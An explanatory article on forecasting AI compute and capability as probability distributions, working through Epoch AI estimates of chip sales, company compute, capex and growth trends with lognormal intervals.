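# Forecasting AI compute and capability as probability distributions

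## The quantities forecast and the inputs behind them

A forecast of AI compute is an estimate of how much computing power people will have for building and running AI systems at a future date. Forecasters often also estimate what those systems will be able to do. They start from facts that few outsiders know exactly, such as how many AI chips a manufacturer shipped last quarter. A careful forecaster therefore gives a probability distribution, which shows the range of possible values and how likely each part of that range is. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centers.

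Electricity planners need such forecasts because they have to commit early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. Lawmakers need forecasts when they write a compute threshold, a rule that attaches duties to any model whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. A threshold that covers one company today may soon cover dozens. Epoch AI dates the first model in its data above 10^26 operations to February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Other readers want to know when particular capabilities may arrive, which requires inferring what a system can do from computing power, a much less certain step.

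### Units and terms

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.2. Total computation is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, roughly 2 × 10^15, on 8-bit numbers. Its speed is about half that on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so a forecaster who mixes the two figures can be off by a factor of two without noticing.

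Because chips differ in speed, forecasters count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

The compute stock is all the AI computing power in existence at a given date, while additions are what a quarter or a year adds to it. The two can grow at different rates. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You put total sales to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, and estimated that the stock had tripled during the year while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. That implies a stock of about 6.7 million at the start of 2025 and additions of about 13.3 million during the year. If additions grow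 2.7x again in 2026, to 36 million, the stock will reach 56 million. Its growth factor (the number by which it multiplies in a year) will then fall from 3 to 2.8, even though additions are growing as fast as before. The stock's growth factor moves toward that of additions. More recent figures fit this pattern, with additions now growing 2.5x a year and total capacity growing 2.6x, according to the headline figure in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

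Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would take about 8,000 years to do that much computation.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, forecasts that the largest runs will grow about 15x, from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028. It also forecasts that a design that activates a smaller share of the model at each step will double what each FLOP achieves, so effective compute grows 30x. The post then lowers this to perhaps 20x because the 2028 model would be short of training data. An engineer with access to the runs could measure the growth in physical compute, but the multiplier for better methods is a judgment.

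Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median, or 50th percentile, of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so the true figure is as likely to be above that number as below it. The 5th percentile is 1.25 million and the 95th is 2.19 million, which together bound a 90% interval that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. An 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, is narrower.

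Forecasts of compute tend to be off by a multiple, such as a factor of two in either direction. The lognormal distribution suits such errors because the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Two percentiles are enough to determine the distribution. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the 90% interval for the power capacity that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts (GW). The median is the geometric mean of the ends, √(1.0 × 1.9) ≈ 1.38 GW. The spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is ln(1.9 / 1.0) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.195, where 1.645 is the distance in standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. Replacing 1.645 with 1.282 gives the 80% interval, whose ends are 1.38 × e^(±1.282 × 0.195), or about 1.07 and 1.77 GW. Without this conversion, a forecast given as an 80% interval looks more confident than it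 is when compared with one given as a 90% interval.

### Four targets that people confuse

The claim that AI compute is growing fourfold a year may be true or false depending on whose compute it refers to. Epoch AI and related datasets have figures for four quantities that people often use interchangeably.

| Target | Recent level | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| World compute stock | about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 | about 3x in 2025, 2.6x in the latest yearly figure |
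| One company's compute (OpenAI) | 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 | about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Largest training run | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | about 5x a year since 2020 |
| Capability | top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 14 points a year |

The world's stock of AI compute can grow only as fast as factories make chips and buyers find the money for them, but a single company can also grow by taking a larger share. OpenAI's data centers went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW the year after that. Power about tripled each year, and because newer chips do more per watt, computing power roughly quadrupled. OpenAI still had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. A company cannot keep quadrupling its compute each year for long while the world's total only triples. In You's illustration, two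 companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only at roughly the world's rate unless the world's growth speeds up.

Training runs have grown faster still, because a run can use more of the existing chips and also last longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, forecast that compute would grow 4x to 5x a year for the largest runs and 2.3x a year for installed capacity. At the time, a single run used about 2.5% of that capacity while it was under way. If run lengths hold steady, that share would roughly double each year and reach 100% in a little over five years. No developer will get close to all the world's chips, so the two growth rates have to converge before then.

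A company's total compute also doesn't indicate the size of its largest training run. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and in 2025 roughly half went to inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the pattern more generally. If a forecaster assumed that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e all trained one model for a year at 40% of rated speed, the estimate would be about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, some thirty times what the LessWrong author attributes to the biggest models of 2026.

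Compute multiplies from year to year, while capability, as measured by the top score on the Epoch index, has risen by a roughly constant number of points. That rate also depends on things other than scale. It has been 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a hard metric such as the error in predicting the next word, from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly. Even on GPQA, a standard set of science questions, Epoch AI reports that differences in training compute account for less than half of the variation in scores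 (an R² of 0.45). Evaluators did not find Grok 4, for example, markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

### Three routes to a compute figure

Companies rarely publish their compute in FLOP or in chips, so forecasters work it out from something else. There are three usual routes:

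- **Money:** compute = spending × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × duration
- **Supply:** computing power = chips made × performance per chip
- **Power:** compute = watts × FLOP/s per watt × duration

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips deliver in practice. The supply formula gives a speed (FLOP/s, or H100e), the right unit for a stock of chips. The other two formulas give a total (FLOP), the right unit for a training run, or a speed if duration and utilisation are left out. The power formula as written assumes that chips run at full speed, so it also needs the utilisation factor for a real run.

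Estimating compute from money requires a spending figure, a price, and an estimate of the share spent on computing. A rental price per chip-hour already accounts for duration. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 by dividing a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about 209,000 H100e. For a training run, the same rent buys about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at rated speed, or 1.5 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation, so a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at that utilisation would cost about $900 million. The easiest place to go wrong is the spending figure. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on chips, buildings and other long-lived equipment, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the big cloud companies' AI capex pays for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing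 systems. A forecaster who converts all of it into chips will therefore overestimate compute.

The supply route requires the chips' specifications and either shipments by chip type or the revenue and average prices needed to infer them. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Each is rated at 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so together they equal about 920,000 H100e. This route covers the whole world better than the others do, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses it, but it counts all chips sold, including those not yet installed. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, 16 million of You's 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. If the delay is two quarters, 12 million were.

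Estimating compute from power requires a figure in watts, a list of the chips drawing that power, and certainty about what the figure includes. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, used this method to guess the size of the largest recent runs. In that estimate, a 300-megawatt site holds about 200,000 H100s with a combined 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and three months at 40% utilisation yields 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The site's power works out to 1,500 watts per chip, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts, which includes the server and its surroundings. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, and dividing the site's total power by that number would roughly double the estimate.

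### Why run two routes

The routes use different evidence, so an error in one usually doesn't affect the other. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 from both power and spending, and got 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. The spending estimate also helps interpret the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed, which could mean the draw of the computing equipment alone or of whole buildings, including cooling. If it means whole buildings, the power estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e, below the spending estimate's 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Epoch AI gives the whole-building reading a probability of 10%.

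The two estimates for the end of 2024 agree less closely, at 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending, though their intervals overlap. The weak point is probably that OpenAI's spending figures are yearly totals. When spending more than doubles from one year to the next, the rate on December 31 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth. Epoch AI kept the power estimate because OpenAI had disclosed its capacity for that date.

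Estimates of Anthropic's compute based on power capacity and on spending disagree. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's, or the two figures may use different accounting. Evidence from data centers supports the larger estimate. Two Amazon campuses that Epoch AI links to Anthropic together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. If Anthropic's total were 42% of OpenAI's, it would be about 730,000 H100e, leaving little for the many Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total is 1.19 million H100e, with a wide interval.

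A cross-check can also be too loose to detect an error. *AI in 2030* starts its energy projection from 10 terawatt-hours of AI electricity use in 2023 and checks this against 3.7 million H100 equivalents in mid-2024, which at 700 watts each would use 23 terawatt-hours a year. Epoch AI calls the two figures fairly consistent, given growth in between. But a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which raises the second figure to about 46 terawatt-hours, probably too high to be consistent with the first.

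### Splitting or extrapolating

All three routes split compute into inputs, but a forecaster can instead extend the past trend in total compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested this in 2024. GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 1 × 10^25 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI chose 4x to 5x with the later models already in its data. Models released up to June 2020 would have supported rates from 3.2x (all notable models) to 6.9x (the largest ones), which put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate is near the middle of that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom after less than three years.

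Splitting a total into its inputs does not by itself narrow that range. Growth factors multiply, so fitting a trend to each input over the same years and multiplying the trends gives the original trend in the total. The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) breaks into 1.6x more chips and 1.6x more performance per chip. Extending both trends to 2030 gives the same forecast as extending the 2.5x trend.

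Splitting training compute into its inputs helps when the forecaster knows something about one input that the total hides. Training time is the best example. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute grows 4.8x a year and run length grows 1.4x a year, but runs much longer than a year look unlikely. Once runs stop lengthening, compute growth falls to 4.8 / 1.4 ≈ 3.4x a year unless developers add hardware faster. Over four years, the slower rate reduces compute by almost a factor of four relative to the earlier trend, and a forecaster couldn't anticipate this from the plotted total alone. It is hard to tell whether the slowdown has begun. *AI in 2030* cites reports that training time had already settled at around two months, while Epoch AI's growth figure in November 2026 was still 5x. Developers may have made up the difference with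 more chips, but Epoch AI also has little data on closed models after early 2025.

But each new input adds error. Suppose a forecaster knows each of three inputs to within 1.5x either way, with 90% confidence, and the errors are independent. The squares of the log errors add, so the combined log error is √3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.70, and the product is known to within e^0.70 ≈ 2x. If the errors all point the same way, the product can be off by 1.5³ ≈ 3.4x. A forecaster who can predict next year's total to within 1.6x by extending a steady trend would do worse by splitting it into these three inputs.

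So the choice depends mostly on the horizon. Over a year or two, few inputs have time to hit a limit, and a forecast that simply extends the trend is hard to improve on. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the big cloud companies' capex was on track with an earlier projection. Over five years, some input probably will hit a limit. *AI in 2030* still takes the trend as the default at that range. It examines investment, data, chips and electricity and finds no single compelling reason to depart from the trend before 2030, though the trend requires training runs that draw about 10 GW each.

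## Estimating today's compute and spending as ranges

Every growth forecast multiplies a starting level, which is also uncertain. For a given type of chip, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5x in either direction from the median. If an estimate of the world's total were off by that much, and the total grew 2.6x a year, the forecast date for reaching any given level would be off by about five months. An error of that size is large in a forecast for next year but small in one for 2030.

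### Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data, and Nvidia's accounts are the best public evidence on any chipmaker's sales. The accounts don't give the number of chips sold each quarter, so Epoch AI estimates it from revenue.

The starting figure is Nvidia's revenue from data center computing, which the company reports separately from networking equipment. It was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, and so roughly covers calendar 2024, not 2025. Software and cloud services account for 1% to 4% of the total, which leaves about 97.5% for hardware.

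Epoch AI then splits the hardware revenue by type of chip, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. About 80% came from the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and its higher-memory version, the H200. Most of the rest came from the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, and from the first chips of the next generation, Blackwell.

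Prices are harder to pin down, because Nvidia doesn't publish them and press reports mix up bare chips with whole servers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the H100 at $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, while listed prices for complete servers worked out to about $35,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. The calculation is then:

- $102.3 billion × 0.80 × 0.975 ≈ $79.8 billion of Hopper revenue
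- $79.8 billion / $28,300 (the geometric mean of the two prices) ≈ 2.8 million chips

At $32,000 per chip, the same revenue implies 2.5 million chips, and at $25,000 it implies 3.2 million. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which use separate revenue splits for each period, add up to 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

The last step converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e). A Hopper counts as 1, a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. In the quarterly data, H20s make up a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in 2024 but only 4% of the total computing power. Comparing countries by number of chips would therefore greatly overstate how much computing power Chinese buyers got.

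Nvidia has since given totals to check this against. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its chip total is only 2% too low, but its estimate of computing power is about 7% too low, because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which has about 2.5 times the computing power of a Hopper. The model may undercount them partly because it assigns too much revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, which would pay for some 200,000 Blackwells, a little under half of the number missing.

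The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's changelog, its staff fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made the code use higher prices than intended. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised the price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. Because Nvidia's disclosure helped set the prices, matching it isn't an independent test of the method, and the Blackwell estimate, which is 15% low, is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be.

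### Turning a low and a high into a distribution

The price range above has only two numbers, but they are enough to determine a lognormal distribution, as they were for Anthropic's power capacity. For any range from a to b, the parameters are:

- μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2
- σ = (ln b − ln a) / (2z)

Here e^μ is the median, and z is 1.28 for an 80% interval or 1.645 for a 90% interval. For Hopper prices, μ is 10.25, and σ is 0.075 if the range is a 90% interval or 0.096 if it is an 80% interval. Reading an 80% range as a 90% one therefore makes σ 22% too small.

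Dividing a fixed revenue by a lognormal price gives a lognormal number of chips with the same σ, so comparing this σ with that of the full estimate shows how much of the uncertainty comes from price. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 467,000 to 647,000 Hoppers, which corresponds to a σ of 0.099. Price alone gives a σ of 0.075, so if the errors are independent, the other inputs contribute √(0.099² − 0.075²) ≈ 0.065. Price therefore accounts for a little over half of the variance, and most of the rest presumably comes from uncertainty about how revenue divides among chip types.

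The shape of the distribution hardly matters over ranges this narrow. When Epoch AI switched its prices for AMD's and Google's chips from uniform and normal distributions to lognormal ones, the medians and intervals barely changed. The shape matters more over wide ranges. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that range is treated as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median is about 690,000 and the mean is about 790,000, while the midpoint of the range is 950,000. A forecaster who wants the expected total of several such estimates has to add the means, because the sum of the medians will be too low.

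A lognormal doesn't fit some quantities, such as shares, which can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI research division, had 33% to 80% (90% interval) of Meta's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A lognormal with that interval puts a little under 1% of its probability above 100%, so the model cuts the distribution off at a share of 90%.

Other uncertainties are closer to a yes-or-no question. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was installing a second batch of 110,000 chips at its Colossus 2 site around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that any of them were running by December 31. The simulation first draws whether any were running, and then how many. The resulting distribution is lopsided, with a median of 635,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000. If it were lognormal, its median would be the geometric mean of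 the interval's ends, 680,000. Readers can make the same comparison to spot a hidden either-or assumption in a published interval. OpenAI's median of 1.74 million is above the geometric mean of its interval, 1.65 million, because of the 10% chance that its power figure refers to whole buildings.

### Weaker evidence for other chips

Through 2025, Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and didn't sell them, so there is no sales revenue to base an estimate on. It buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, and its executives said custom processors made up 65% to 70% of such revenue. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion of revenue from Meta and attributes the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google.

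The price of a TPU isn't public either, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v5p costs about $2,600 to make. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which would put its price between $5,200 and $7,400, a difference of more than 40%.

The mix of TPU versions matters even more, and the estimate of it relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, after such advice, Epoch AI revised the mix and the margins. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, because the new mix had more of the faster versions. The revenue split has also become harder to estimate since then. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta,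 alongside Google's own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e.

The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was further off. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated that Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They guessed that this was about half of all those deployed, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon then announced 1.4 million, well below that range. The main error was guessing that the campuses held half the chips, though they probably also held fewer than estimated, about 1 million according to Epoch AI's later estimate. Morgan Stanley had used manufacturing data to forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million for 2025, but You and colleagues judged that too low because the two campuses alone seemed to hold as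 many.

Epoch AI later put the same kind of evidence into a simulation with a wide range for each share. The simulation gave a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The median was still too high, but the wider interval included Amazon's figure of 1.4 million.

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' counts, which disagree. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips for 2025, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI favours SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's count includes more of the older, slower chip and comes to about 390,000 H100e at the same conversion rates, which is below the interval. In the notes to its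 data file, Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei unit counts "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

The best evidence sometimes covers companies that add little to the world total. Cambricon, a small Chinese chip designer, publishes the number of chips it sells. After removing low-cost chips for small devices, Epoch AI estimates that it sold 110,000 AI chips in 2025. Their combined computing power was about 29,000 H100e, or 0.2% of what was added worldwide that year.

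### From chips sold to chips in use

A count of chips sold doesn't show how many are running or who is using them. For labs inside larger companies, Epoch AI starts with the chips that the parent company owns, multiplies by the share in operation, and multiplies again by the lab's share of those. The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, at the end of 2025 is:

| Quantity | Median | 90% interval | High end / low end |
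|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million | 1.4 |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55% to 88% | 1.6 |
| DeepMind's share of working chips | 46% | 32% to 67% | 2.1 |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |

The three widths, combined as independent log errors, give the 2.5 in the last row. DeepMind's share accounts for over 60% of the variance, so a better count of TPUs would do little to narrow the final interval. That share is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's AI compute serves cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use about 35% of that half and that DeepMind uses about 57% of the other half.

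The share of chips in operation depends on how long they take to install. Epoch AI assumes one and a half to six months but has little direct evidence for this range. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company that specialises in AI, reported about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. In between, overheating racks delayed many Blackwell installations by months.

Applying the typical delay to every chip can give a wrong estimate when the stock is growing quickly, even if that typical delay is correct. Suppose two-thirds of chips start running a year after sale and the rest start immediately. If cumulative sales rose from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e during 2025, as in You's figures, assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give an estimate of 6.7 million H100e in operation at the end of the year. The true number would be 11.1 million, because a third of the 13.3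 million H100e sold that year would already be running.

Retired chips have mattered much less so far. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, and chips probably last only three to six years. But the chips in its data that were sold in 2022 total only about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the total sold by the end of 2025. Removing all chips sold through 2023 would lower that total by about 8%. Retirements will matter more if growth slows, because older chips will then make up a larger share of the total.

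Renting creates a risk of counting the same chips twice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures assign their rented compute to the cloud companies that supply it. Adding the two labs' 2.9 million H100e to the cloud companies' totals would inflate the estimate of the world's stock by about 15%. A chip could be counted three times, since Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again.

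Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more compute, because part of each interval comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than the median estimate, both companies probably have more than their own median estimates.

All of these figures also use rated speeds, and the gap between rated and real performance varies by chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, though this may not reflect real performance. The gap also depends on the task, since running a trained model can depend as much on memory and the links between chips as on arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power at rated speeds grew 2.6x. H100e is therefore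 a reasonable unit for forecasting training, but forecasting how many agents can run requires a different one.

### From capex to chips

Companies announce capex budgets before they receive the chips, so capex can give an earlier estimate than sales. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, multiplied each company's announced 2025 spending by the share that would go to AI servers and divided by the cost per H100e.

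| Company | Announced for 2025 | Share on AI servers (2024 share) | Spending on AI servers | Cost per H100e | H100e gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% (55%) | $56 billion | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% (42%) | $44 billion | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% (33%) | $48 billion | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | 54% (50%) | $35 billion | $22,000 | 1.6 million |

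Only the announced spending is a public figure, and the result depends heavily on the other two inputs, the share spent on AI servers and the cost per H100e. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent 55% on AI servers and paid $39,000 per H100e. With those values, $80 billion would buy only 1.1 million H100e, less than half of the projection. The lower cost for 2025, $23,000, was reasonable because Blackwells do much more computation per dollar. It is near the top of the range of available prices: SemiAnalysis' prices for Blackwell racks work out to $17,000 to $19,000 per H100e, and by 2025 the largest buyers were paying about $24,000 per chip for H100 servers.

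Repeating the calculation with ranges shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the share spent on AI servers has a 90% interval of 55% to 80%, and the cost per H100e has one of $17,000 to $28,000. If the two are independent, the lognormal formula gives a median of 2.4 million H100e for Microsoft, the same as Dean's figure, and a 90% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 million. This still treats the $80 billion as certain, though Epoch AI puts Microsoft's capex for calendar 2025 at about $110 billion. Some of the difference may be leases, which only some capex totals include.

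Companies also spend capex on different things. A large part of Amazon's goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle leases its buildings and doesn't count them in its capex, so nearly all of what it reports is computing equipment. A comparison with Meta's and Microsoft's capex would give Oracle 6% of Nvidia's data center purchases in 2025, but Epoch AI raises this to 7% or 8% to allow for the leases. In a rough test of the method, Epoch AI estimated purchases directly from capex and got 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Its main estimates, which draw mostly on analysts' reports and Nvidia's statements, are 21% and 13%. So for companies that buy mainly Nvidia chips, capex gives estimates within about 15% of those from other evidence.

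CoreWeave's 2026 budget allows a similar check. The company expects to spend $30 billion to $35 billion and increase its capacity from 850 megawatts to about 1.7 gigawatts. If all the new capacity powered Blackwells, which need 2.1 to 2.3 kilowatts each including surrounding equipment, it would support about 1 million H100e. That is roughly $33,000 of capex per H100e, or $23,000 for servers alone if they take 70% of the money. The server figure is the same as Dean's for Microsoft in 2025, but the exact match is partly luck, since some of CoreWeave's spending will pay for chips that come online in 2027.

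Dividing other 2026 budgets by $23,000 per H100e will probably underestimate the number of H100e, because Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, although Epoch AI notes that it had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of July. If the cost per H100e falls by a fifth, the same budget buys 25% more. The labs' own compute budgets should not be added to this total, because they are mostly rent for chips already counted in the cloud companies' capex. For example, the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 overlaps with the capex of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

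## Projecting hardware and spending growth

A forecast that starts from the wrong level of hardware or spending is off by the same factor every year, but an error in the growth rate compounds. Forecasters estimate that rate either by fitting a trend to past totals or by combining separate judgments about chips, factories and budgets.

### Fitting a trend

A quantity that grows by the same multiple every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. To find the multiple, the forecaster fits the line

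ln S = a + bt + u

where S is the computing power sold in a quarter, t is the date in years and u is the scatter around the line. The yearly growth factor is e^b. The standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical size of the scatter and t̄ is the average date. More quarters and less scatter both make the slope more certain.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly AI chip sales from 2022 to 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). It estimated growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The interval comes from the standard error of the slope, so it covers only uncertainty about the past growth rate, assuming that sales followed a single exponential trend with random scatter around it. An interval for sales in a single future quarter would be wider because it would also include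 the scatter, but neither interval allows for a change in the trend, which is the larger risk over several years.

### How growth errors compound

Suppose growth will be constant for four years and the forecaster knows only that the yearly factor is between 2.7 and 4.1. The total growth is then between 2.7⁴ ≈ 53x and 4.1⁴ ≈ 283x. The top of the range is 5.3 times the bottom, compared with 1.5 times for a single year.

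If each year instead has its own growth factor, drawn independently from a lognormal distribution with the same 90% interval, high-growth years partly offset low-growth ones. The range for four years then narrows to between 81x and 186x, a 2.3-fold spread. The median is about 122x in both cases.

The standard deviation of one year's log growth, σ, is ln(4.1 / 2.7) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.127. Over T years, the standard deviation of total log growth is Tσ if the rate is constant but unknown, and √T × σ if the years are independent. A forecaster who draws a new growth rate for every simulated year therefore assumes that most of the long-run uncertainty cancels out.

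Whether to assume a constant rate or independent yearly draws depends on why growth might differ from the estimate. If investors lose interest in AI, or if demand is stronger than anyone expected, the effect will probably last for years, so a constant rate is the better assumption. A factory fire is more like an independent draw. A delayed chip can produce even less long-run spread than independent draws do, because the sales missing from one year are made in the next. A model can include both kinds of uncertainty by giving the long-run rate a standard deviation σ₁ and each year's departure from it a standard deviation σ₂. The variance of the log total after T years is then T²σ₁² + Tσ₂². The first term grows faster, so uncertainty about the long-run rate matters more over longer horizons.

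### The 2026 revision

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Four years of growth at 2.5x give 39x, below the whole range of 53x to 283x. A forecaster who had used the January interval as a distribution for future growth would have given about a 1% probability to an average rate of 2.5x or less.

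The January figure may have been right about the past, but it averaged over three different periods, as the quarterly data Epoch AI published with it shows. Sales rose from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 117,000 in the first quarter of 2023, a rate of 1.9x a year. They then reached 534,000 by the last quarter of 2023, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth was slower after that, and a line fitted to the January data from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 has a slope of 2.7x a year. So most of the drop from 3.3x to 2.5x comes from starting the line later, and relatively little from new sales.

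Long forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate they use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) projected how much text the world's chips could generate through 2032, using growth of 3.4x a year. Over six years, that rate multiplies capacity by about 1,500, compared with about 240 at 2.5x a year.

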